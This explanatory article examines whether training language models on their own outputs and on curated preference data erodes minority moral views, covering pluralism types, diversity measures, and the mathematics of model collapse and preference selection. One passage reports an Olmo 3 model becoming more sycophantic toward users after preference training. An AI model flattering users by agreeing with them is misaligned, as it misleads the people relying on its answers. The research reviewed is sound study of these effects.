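# Loss of minority moral viewpoints when language models train on their own outputs

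## Self-training, minority moral views and how loss is measured

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by making such predictions one fragment at a time. Early models learned almost entirely from text that people wrote. Developers now also train models on material that models produced, such as answers, rankings of answers and corrections to answers. This is called self-training when the material comes from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Synthetic data is the wider term for any training data that a model wrote or labelled. Repeated training of this kind can make rare outputs disappear and can later reduce quality, which researchers call model collapse. Whether self-training also removes rare moral and political positions is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

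In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), 74% of 1,001 Swedish adults called having an abortion morally acceptable, 18% said it was not a moral issue, 2% said it depends on the situation, and 5% called it morally unacceptable. Suppose a developer puts the question to a model 10,000 times in varied wording and trains the next model on the answers. If 5% of the answers call abortion morally unacceptable, the next model learns from 500 examples of that view. If only 1% do, it learns from 100, and what it learns from them shapes the training data for the model after it. A round is one pass of this process, in which developers generate data with the current model, select from it and train the next model on the result.

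Developers do something close to this. Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced in January 2026 that Claude constructs many kinds of synthetic training data, including responses and rankings of possible responses, and that all of it can be used to train future versions of Claude. The standard for that data is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

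### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in web pages, books, code and other sources. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next fragment more probable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective encourages the model to give each answer about as often as the writers of the text gave it. If one in twenty passages on abortion condemns it, the model should condemn it about one time in twenty. These proportions reflect the views of the people who wrote the text, who are not a representative sample of Swedes or of any other public.

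A model at this point is usually called a base model, and what developers do next to make it follow instructions is called post-training (*Position*, 2025). Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model sees instructions paired with target responses and learns to produce those responses. *Instella* (2025) describes a simple example, a small model trained for three passes over 2.3 million such pairs before a final stage of preference training.

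Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers that the model has generated, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The first model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a model rates the answers instead of people.

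Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For each prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by minimising −log σ(β(a − b)). Here a is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and b is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy.

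A single preference pair records which answer won, but not whether one rater in twenty would have picked the other. Sorensen and colleagues make much the same objection to RLHF, which they say assumes that a model should fit an "average" human preference and so treats variation among people as noise. The objection applies fully even when every rater is human.

### Where model output enters

According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), synthetic data is appealing because human annotation is expensive or slow, while a model can generate large amounts of data for a narrow purpose. The paper also shows model output being used as early as pretraining. One of its prompts has a model rewrite any document, whatever its content or format, in the high-quality English of Wikipedia. A pamphlet against abortion rewritten this way should still make the same claims, but no longer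 in its author's voice.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes the later stages of training in detail. The fine-tuning set for the smaller reasoning model holds about 2.27 million examples. Many of the chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. The answers, and the reasoning behind them, come from DeepSeek R1, another developer's model. A user's question about abortion would therefore reach Olmo paired with a machine's reply. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a newer variant, self-distillation, in which the same weights serve as both teacher and student. The teacher copy sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and the student copy learns to match its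 predictions. According to the survey, this is the most closed training loop in routine use.

Models write training tasks as well as answers. To train Olmo 3 on long documents, its developers had the previous generation, Olmo 2, write questions about scientific papers and recast extracts as quizzes, dialogues and debates. This is self-training in the strict sense because both models belong to the same family, whereas the DeepSeek answers came from outside it. The difference matters when identifying what caused a loss of viewpoints, because a teacher model from another company introduces its own narrowing of views before any self-training loop begins.

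Rejection sampling adds a selection step, in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and a check discards those that fail. For Python problems, the Olmo developers drew up to 16 responses per prompt from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. No such test exists for moral questions, so a judge has to decide which answers to keep. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not. People also write selection rules. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers removed examples with too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. Even if one approves of that rule, it deliberately removes a political outlook, so a fair test of self-training has to separate its effects from unintended losses.

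In self-critique, a model corrects its own drafts. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes the method of that name, which Anthropic developed. In the first phase, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a list of principles and revises it, perhaps several times. The final revisions become training data. In the second phase, the model generates two answers to the same prompt, a separate model rates which one fits the principles better, and those ratings are used to train a reward model. In *Claude's Constitution*, which explains the original method, Anthropic reports that the model received no human data on harmlessness. Fortune (2026) still described critique and revision as central to how Anthropic trains Claude.

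Preference labels written by models are now common outside Anthropic too. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) recounts that Lee and colleagues showed AI feedback can replace human labels at scale, and that Yuan and colleagues went on to use loops in which a model scores its own outputs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. In *Thomson* (2026), the judge compares candidate answers two at a time, and the one with the most wins becomes the preferred answer. The developers kept the judge's own model family out of the candidate pool because judges may favour answers that resemble their own, but this does not address a moral outlook that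 most families share.

### What makes a moral view a minority view

A minority moral view is a moral or political position that a small part of the relevant population holds. Whether a view counts as a minority view therefore depends on which population is chosen. In Sweden, 5% of people condemn abortion, compared with 93% in Indonesia. Pew Research Center (2026) found the same reversal on homosexuality, which 5% of Germans and 96% of Nigerians call morally unacceptable. Groups within a country also differ. In Sweden, 7% of Christians condemn abortion, compared with 2% of people with no religion. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population should be for a general-purpose chatbot with users everywhere, but leave the question open.

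A view can meet this definition and still be wrong or harmful. Many Germans would see the 5% in their country as a danger to gay people. The share of people who hold a moral view can also change quickly. In 2013, 59% of Kenyan adults told Pew that divorce was wrong; in 2025, 30% did. In India, the share rose from 53% to 65%. Since a view can go from majority to minority in twelve years without its merits changing, the number of people who hold it indicates only whether it is at risk of becoming rare in a training set.

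### Three kinds of loss

A model endorses a view when it gives that view as its own answer, and represents a view when it can state and argue it well on request. The Swedish dissent can therefore be lost in more than one way.

A model trained on its own outputs may stop endorsing a minority moral view. For example, it might never answer that abortion is wrong, even when asked directly a thousand times. Such a model has lost distributional pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues define as giving each answer with the same probability as a chosen population. They also note that matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions along with its harmless ones, and that answers that vary between users are a fault in settings that need tight control, such as customer support.

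The model may also stop mentioning a minority view. A user who asks what people think about abortion then gets a survey of opinion that leaves out dissenters. This is a loss of Overton pluralism, under which a single answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model can present this range without ever endorsing a view, so Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. A badly drawn range also produces false balance, giving a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one.

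The most severe loss is when a model can no longer argue for a minority view at all. A user who asks for the best case that abortion is wrong gets a caricature, or the majority's case prefaced by an apology. The model has lost steerable pluralism, the ability to answer faithfully from a given perspective on request. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge, since a developer may deliberately have it refuse some perspectives, such as hate speech.

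A model can lose one of these without losing the others. A model that always answers "acceptable" may still write an excellent case for the other side. Someone who wants that case has lost little, but someone who uses the model to simulate Swedish opinion, or who takes its first answer as advice, no longer gets the dissenting view at all.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the percentage of the model's answers that express the view minus the percentage of people who hold it. If 5% of people hold the view and the model expresses it in 1% of its answers, the difference is minus four points. Measuring rare views takes many samples, because a model that expresses a view 5% of the time still has about a 36% chance of never expressing it in 20 answers.

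Other measures use the full distribution of answers. Entropy is the sum, over all answers, of −p log₂ p, where p is an answer's share. It is zero when every answer is the same and grows as answers spread out. Jensen–Shannon distance compares two distributions by measuring how far each lies from their average. The version used here ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. The table compares the Swedish answers, rounded to 75, 20 and 5, with those of three imaginary models.

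| | Acceptable | Not a moral issue | Unacceptable | Change in dissent | Entropy (bits) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 20 | 5 | – | 0.99 | 0 |
| Model A | 79 | 21 | 0 | −5 points | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 58 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 0 | −5 points | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Model A has lost the dissenting view entirely and Model B has kept its full share, yet both are the same distance from the public's distribution of views. Model C has also lost the dissenting view, but its entropy is slightly higher than the public's. An experiment that reports only entropy or only distance can therefore miss the disappearance of a view held by 5% of people, or suggest a loss that never happened.

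Coverage suits the second kind of loss. To measure it, an assessor lists the reasonable views and counts how many an answer sets out. However, assessors can disagree about which views belong on the list. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct when "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds" would agree with it, and merely reasonable when "significant swaths" would. In Sweden, 92% of adults say that abortion is acceptable or not a moral issue. One assessor could treat that as an overwhelming majority and leave the dissenting view off the list, while another could look at Indonesia and include it. An answer that sets out only the views that abortion is acceptable and that it is not a moral issue would cover the whole of the first list but only two of the three views on the second.

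Success at steering is a suitable measure for the third kind of loss. The tester asks for an answer from the dissenting viewpoint, and a person or a model judge (a language model prompted to score answers) decides whether the result is faithful. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires a steerable model to express a value at the strength the user asked for, so a request for mild unease about abortion should not produce strong condemnation. Its results also give reason for caution about model judges. When several models scored the same texts from −10 to 10 for how far each supported or opposed a value, the scores flipped between support and opposition at a rate of 48%. Having the judges rank texts against one another lowered the rate to 29%, which is still a lot of disagreement over which side a text is on. A model judge that misreads the dissenters' case may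 also accept a caricature that people who hold the view would catch.

### The comparison that the evidence has to make

Suppose a model condemns abortion in 5% of its answers before post-training and in 1% afterwards. This drop alone does not show that self-training caused the loss. The same drop could occur if most human raters rejected the dissenting answer, or if human writers were told to stay neutral. To attribute the loss to self-training, researchers need to show that self-generated data narrows the model's values more than the same training on human data would.

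In a clean test, researchers train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and the same algorithm. People write the answers or labels for one copy, and the model writes them for the other. Any narrowing of viewpoints that appears in both copies comes from post-training itself, and only the difference between the copies can be attributed to self-generated data. Several rounds of training are better than one because the concern is that losses build up.

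Researchers have made roughly this comparison for other traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after its DPO stage. When training restarted from the fine-tuned model, using the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than using pairs built with a preference heuristic, so the source of the preference data mattered even when the starting model was the same. Neither set of pairs used human labels, so the result doesn't show how the effects of machine and human feedback differ.

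Released models are harder to learn from. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can observe self-improvement inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish, which rarely lets anyone separate the human from the synthetic part of a training mix. Public opinion also changes while the models do. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the share of Americans who accept each of five behaviours, including birth control and gambling, fell by six to nine points in a single year. On those behaviours, American opinion would have moved six to nine points away from a model whose answers never changed.

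## Theory: how rare views vanish through repeated sampling

Most discussion of model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* article in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model in a series learns from text that the previous model generated. They found that the tails of the original distribution, its improbable outputs, disappear first, which they call early collapse. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and usually varies much less. If moral views behave like other outputs, an opinion that one person in fifty holds could disappear well before the model's writing became noticeably worse.

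Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that build up with each round of training. The main one comes from finite sampling, because a sample may miss a rare item entirely. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a fair die. If ten rolls include no 2, which happens about 16% of the time, reweighting the die to match them means it will never show a 2 again.

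Another error comes from limited model capacity. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. If the data were opinions from two camps, the curve could peak at a compromise that nobody in either camp holds. The last error comes from the learning algorithm, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

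Shumailov and colleagues tested their account on OPT-125m, a Meta language model that is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), had it generate the next 64, and trained the next model on this output. They scored the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

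Fine-tuning on real text improved perplexity from 115 to 34. When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. Mixing in a random 10% of the original text each time kept the damage minor. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The outputs increasingly clustered around sequences to which the original model would have assigned high probability, but later models also began to produce sequences that the original would never have produced. This makes diversity harder to measure, because a diversity score can rise just as easily when a model produces nonsense as when it expresses dissenting views.

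The experiment is weak evidence about moral views, partly because it used encyclopedia articles. It also generated text with beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing at random. This discards improbable text by design, so the experiment can't show how much is lost through sampling alone.

### Sampling alone

Suppose a share p of a model's answers expresses some view. In each round, a developer samples n answers and trains the next model on them, and that model reproduces the view's share of that sample exactly. The chance that none of the n answers expresses the view is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a view with a 2% share, this is 13% when n is 100 and about two in a billion when n is 1,000. A share of zero is permanent, which mathematicians call an absorbing state, because a model that never expresses the view produces no examples of it for the next model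 to learn from.

A view can also drift towards zero over many rounds. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly chosen answers express different views, which for two views is 2p(1 − p). The share in the next round, p′, has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so the expected value of p′(1 − p′) is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n). Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round and halves in about 0.69n rounds, which is about 69 rounds for 100 answers and 6,900 for 10,000. Larger samples in later rounds slow the loss further. If the developer starts with 100 answers and doubles the number every round, expected diversity never falls below 98% of its starting level.

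This kind of drift isn't biased against minorities, so the expected share of a 5% view remains 5% after any number of rounds. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a view's chance of eventually vanishing is one minus its starting share. A 5% view therefore has a 95% chance of vanishing and a 5% chance of becoming the only view left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by what happens in a single run, because developers can't afford to train many series of models and average the results. The one series that a developer trains can lose a 5% view even though the view's average share across many series would still be 5%.

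### How long the loss takes

Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data. If an item starts with λ examples, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The table applies this formula to moral views and gives the highest possible chance that a view has vanished.

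| Examples at the start | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 38% | 91% |
| 500 | practically 0 | 0.006% | 37% |

The risk that sampling noise will remove a view depends on how many answers express it. A view with 500 examples, such as 5% of 10,000 answers, is very unlikely to disappear within 100 rounds, but a view with five examples is at risk of disappearing within ten. The number can be small even in a huge dataset. A training set of two million examples might include only 100 answers about abortion, of which five condemn it.

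Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, at least for simple distributions and models that fit their data nearly as well as possible. Their bounds also held for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, when they generated a million tokens per round. Yet experiments with larger language models have reported repeated phrases within ten generations.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces the fast loss of varied wording to a software setting in vLLM, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, vLLM can give every request in a batch the same random draws and repeat those draws in every generation. Fine-tuning makes the tokens those draws selected more probable, so the same draws then select them by a wider margin. If 10,000 answers to one prompt share the same draws, they amount to a sample of one.

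When Liu and Han removed the repeated draws, five models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. Three others became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. The repeated draws also had lasting effects. After three generations with them, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its diversity when each request got its own seed, but one phrase still opened 46% of its samples. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in data from a peer-reviewed collapse experiment on a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. Some published evidence of rapid collapse may therefore reflect a seed setting more than self-training.

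### Low-temperature sampling

Developers can adjust a model's probabilities before sampling. The usual control is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones. With two views, temperature raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/T.

Out of 10,000 answers sampled at temperature T = 0.7, the number expressing a 5% view falls from 500 to 147 after one round, about 25 after two and about 2 after three. Sampling noise alone would need hundreds of rounds to reduce the view this much. A larger sample doesn't prevent the decline, because every round lowers the view's share. Even at T = 0.9, the view falls from 5% to 1.7% in three rounds.

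This calculation is only an illustration, because temperature acts on tokens rather than views. It is exact if the whole answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no". In longer answers, the effect depends on how people with each view phrase it. If a model has 20 equally likely opening words, of which 19 lead to approval of abortion and one leads to condemnation, lowering the temperature for the first word changes nothing. But if approval always begins with the same word and the 5% condemnation is spread evenly over five others, one round at T = 0.7 cuts condemnation to 0.7%, about half the figure in the simple calculation.

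*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared ways of choosing tokens over nine generations of training on purely synthetic text. Deterministic methods, such as always taking the most probable token, caused the most severe collapse. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text and reduced diversity by 70% in both models. These results fit the idea that sharpened sampling speeds up the loss of rare outputs, although the experiment measured variety in wording, not in opinions.

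### Forecasting which rare groups disappear

The simple calculations assume that a model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, instead trained generators for one round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measured their outputs. They combined these measurements with exact sampling probabilities to forecast the result of six rounds. They defined failure as the most typical examples of a rare group falling below half their original share.

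Zhang and colleagues tested ten types of generator on simple two-dimensional data, using training sets of 128 examples that mixed fresh real data with the previous model's output. For nine of the ten, the forecasts of failure risk were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose outputs strayed further from the real data in every round, the average error was 16.4 points. Researchers can therefore predict a good deal about later rounds from one round, provided the model keeps responding to its data in the same way.

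They also tested the method on small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare group at 20% of the real images. With 72 real images in each training set, the typical bags failed in 9% of runs. Adding random noise to the synthetic images raised this to 35%. In the noisy runs, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

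Something similar could happen to a moral view. A model might still express some objection to abortion in 5% of its answers, but with vague unease in place of the arguments that committed opponents actually make. Counting dissenting answers would not reveal this loss. Results from clothing pictures can't establish that this happens to moral arguments, but they give researchers a reason to check the content of dissenting answers as well as their number.

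### The dispute over what model collapse means

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the alarm about model collapse comes from confusion about terms. The researchers examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern a model's average error on real data, while others concern shrinking variance, the disappearance of rare data or the appearance of false data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen at all, but another team concluded that collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising.

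Schaeffer and colleagues find the same problem in the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples moves the curve ever further from the original on average. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, but a reader might attribute it to the vanishing tails because the curve also narrows to a point.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many alarming results unrealistically assume replacement, in which each round discards all earlier data. Developers usually keep old text and add to it. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the simplest model, the expected number of rounds before only one output remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. For a dataset the size of the public internet, they say, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total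 collapse.

These are good reasons to doubt that synthetic data will make future models useless, but they are less reassuring about minority views. The estimate of trillions is for losing every output except one, and a view with few examples can vanish much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues focus on pretraining, where datasets are largest, and accept that others may object to leaving out later stages. They also note that the proofs in favour of keeping old data concern average error, and that researchers had not connected them to the loss of rare data. They predict that models will lose some rare data, but they don't know how much or how fast.

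Answers can also converge without training. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, had models answer questions using web pages, then replaced or supplemented those pages with articles based on the models' own answers. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the models ended up giving essentially the same response every time. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this repeated use of a fixed model from model collapse, because the weights never change, and adds that diversity can increase.

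### From rare text to rare values

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse removes under-represented viewpoints. They reason that the views of marginalised groups, like uncommon languages and dialects, often lie in the tails of the distribution, which repeated training erodes. Shumailov and colleagues likewise remark that improbable events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Both arguments rely on an often weak link between improbable text and unpopular values.

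A view can be widely discussed even if few answers endorse it. Few Swedes condemn abortion, yet the case against it appears in sermons, court rulings, philosophy textbooks and articles by people who reject that case. In a hypothetical example, a pretraining corpus contains a million passages that state the case, but only five answers in the self-training set endorse it. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, the model could stop endorsing the view within ten rounds, even though the million passages had taught it to represent the view.

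In the simple calculation, each model learns only from the last round's sample, so a view that vanishes from one sample never returns. A real language model can escape this absorbing state because post-training starts from a model that has already learned from a large corpus. Such a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, and prompting it for the dissenting case can make that case probable again. Further training might still weaken the model's ability to recover the view this way.

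Rare wording and rare values don't always occur together. Someone can defend a popular opinion in strange prose or an unpopular one in the style of an encyclopedia. A model might therefore lose thousands of unusual phrases but still express every moral position, or it might keep a rich vocabulary while always expressing the majority view. Many collapse experiments measure how varied the wording is, which doesn't show whether minority moral positions survive.

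Moral views are also connected, but the formula treats each as a separate item. A model that still reasons well from Catholic ethics about euthanasia may be able to reconstruct a Catholic answer on abortion, even if its latest training set contained none. However, training on majority answers to many other questions could also shift its answer on abortion toward the majority view. The sampling theory does not predict which effect is stronger.

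Jarvis and colleagues' argument is strongest for views that are rarely given as answers and rarely discussed. They point out that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real data, and that communities with little text online often can't afford to collect more. For example, if people pass on a moral tradition mainly by word of mouth, in a language with few written sources, a model would have few examples of anyone endorsing its judgments and few descriptions of the reasoning behind them. The model could then lose the ability to explain the tradition as well as the tendency to answer from it.

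## Theory: how selecting preferred answers removes minority views

Sampling noise doesn't change a view's expected share, but developers rarely train on a random sample of a model's answers. They select answers using human preferences, a reward model or a filter, which researchers call curation. If this selection tends to favor rival views over a minority moral view, the minority view's expected share falls in every round, however large the sample.

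### A single round of preference training

In RLHF, developers usually train a model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new model and the reference model. If training reaches the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward.

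The rewards usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Answer B, which 40% of raters prefer, falls to 1.7% of the model's answers.

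Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. The rewards in the example reproduce the raters' split perfectly, so a more accurate reward model would not help. Xiao and colleagues trace the bias to the KL term. A larger β helps only in special cases. One such case is a model that starts at 50/50, which ends at 60/40 when β = 1, matching the raters' split. But if a model condemns abortion in 5% of its answers and 5% of raters prefer that answer, training at β = 1 cuts the share to 0.3%, because training counts the majority's preference twice, once in the reference model and again in the reward.

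Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which is larger for less probable answers. The model then maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), which makes π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)) at the optimum. These are the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, so a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split among answers. In free text, the bonus also rewards improbable nonsense, so they develop a conditional version for language models. If the raters under-represent a view, neither version can restore it.

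The 60/40 example shows the loss of a minority view only if 40% of people firmly hold it. Comparisons pooled from all raters would give the same numbers if every rater slightly preferred A and picked it 60% of the time. In that case, a model that nearly always gives A would suit everyone.

### Repeated selection

Suppose a developer generates a large pool of K candidate answers and a rater picks one. In the many-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's chance of winning is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the whole pool. The developer repeats this many times and trains the next model on the winners. About K·p(x) of the candidates express view x, and each has weight exp(r(x)), so the view's share in the next round is

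p′(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r) over the current model's answers.

If the majority answer's reward is 1 higher than the minority answer's, a rater comparing the two picks the majority answer 73% of the time. Each round then divides the odds of the minority view by about 2.72, so a 5% share falls to 1.9%, then 0.7%, then 0.3%. After ten rounds, a sample of 10,000 answers would most likely contain no example of the view. A gap of only 0.1, which gives the majority answer 52.5% of comparisons, still halves the minority's odds every seven rounds. The decline is slower when raters choose from a small pool. With a reward gap of 1 and only two answers at a time, the 5% share falls to 2.8%, 1.5% and then 0.8% over the first three rounds.

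Ten rounds of large-pool selection have the same effect on a model as one round of ideal RLHF at β = 0.1, because both multiply each answer's probability by exp(10r) before rescaling. At a lower β, one round of RLHF is equivalent to more rounds of selection.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied this loop with a single fixed reward. They proved that the model's average reward approaches its maximum while the variance of the reward shrinks, until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. This optimises human preferences on average, but it also eliminates the views of people whose preferred answer scores second.

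Different views can survive together under one reward only if their scores are exactly equal. A reward that measured how well an answer was argued, regardless of which side it took, would not change each view's expected share of answers. Whether real reward models come close to this is an empirical question.

The formula is the same for human raters and a model judge, so if their preferences match, one round of selection removes as much of a view with either. Self-training adds to the loss because each round starts from answers that the previous round already narrowed. A developer who generates fresh candidates from the same base model each time loses only as much as one round removes.

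### When a developer and the public both select

Users also select answers when they share some and ignore others, and what they share can end up in later training data. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues model this process in *The Alignment Game* (2026) with two curators, an owner (the developer) and a public, each with a fixed reward function. In every round, the owner selects from the model's outputs, the model trains on that selection, and the public selects from the new model's outputs. The public's choices join the dataset, and the original data gradually becomes a negligible fraction of it.

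Diversity is lost faster when the two curators agree about which answers are best. If they give top scores to the same answers, all others disappear exponentially fast, and the remaining answers keep their original proportions relative to one another.

If the two curators' top-rated answers overlap only in part, the model keeps only the answers they share. For example, the owner might give its top score to "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" as answers about abortion, while the public gives its top score to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The model then ends up always calling abortion acceptable, even though each of the lost answers tied for one curator's top score.

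If the two sets don't overlap, Falahati and colleagues find that only the owner's top-rated answers survive, and the public chooses among them. This result depends on how the public's choices feed back into training. If both selections fully shaped each new model and the pools were large, every round would multiply an answer's probability by the exponential of the sum of its two rewards. The order of selection would then not matter, and the answer with the highest total reward would win, even if it was neither side's favourite.

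Falahati and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using response length as a stand-in for values. When the owner and the public both wanted four-word responses, the average length settled at four words within ten rounds. When the owner wanted shorter responses than the public and their ranges didn't overlap, the average settled at around four words, although the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. If the range was three to four, the result fits the theory, but if it was one to three, the result is a compromise outside both ranges.

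Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the curators' top-rated answers differ, the process cannot have three properties at once:

- Full coverage: answers that only the owner rates highest and answers that only the public rates highest both keep some share indefinitely.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two reward functions leaves the outcome unchanged.
- Independence from the starting point: any two starting models that give every answer some probability lead to the same outcome.

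The paper presents the theorem as a limit on all recursive curation that uses Bradley–Terry choice. That claim is too broad, because a different way of combining the same two preferences can have all three properties.

### Alternating between preferences

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a developer who picks one of two preferences at random for each selection. The developer uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ the rest of the time. For a large pool, the new share is

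p′(x) = p(x) [q exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x))/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). An answer can now survive by pleasing one side very much, without having to please both.

If two rewards each favour a different one of two views by the same amount, and q is one half, the views' shares converge to 50/50 as long as the starting model expresses both. Swapping the rewards doesn't change the result. This case has full coverage, symmetric influence and independence from the starting point. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to curators who select one after the other, as in *The Alignment Game*, but doesn't rule out alternation.

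When the rewards are far enough apart, the first view's long-run share approaches q. Falahati and colleagues show that this is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, an idea from economics. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's weight. A side's gain is measured against the outcome in which the other side gets everything. The result is fair only if the weights are fair. A developer can give Swedes who condemn abortion about 5% of the answers by setting q at 5% for them, but setting it at zero gives them none.

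A small minority has a further problem because most selections use the majority's reward, which reduces the share of the minority's view. Suppose the minority's reward governs a fraction q of selections and places its own view above the rival by Δ. Leaving aside a small tolerance term, Falahati and colleagues prove that the view's long-run share is at least (q − exp(−Δ)) / (1 − exp(−Δ)). This lower bound is above zero only if Δ is greater than ln(1/q). If q is 10%, Δ must exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, which means that people who hold the view would choose it over the rival in more than 91% of comparisons.

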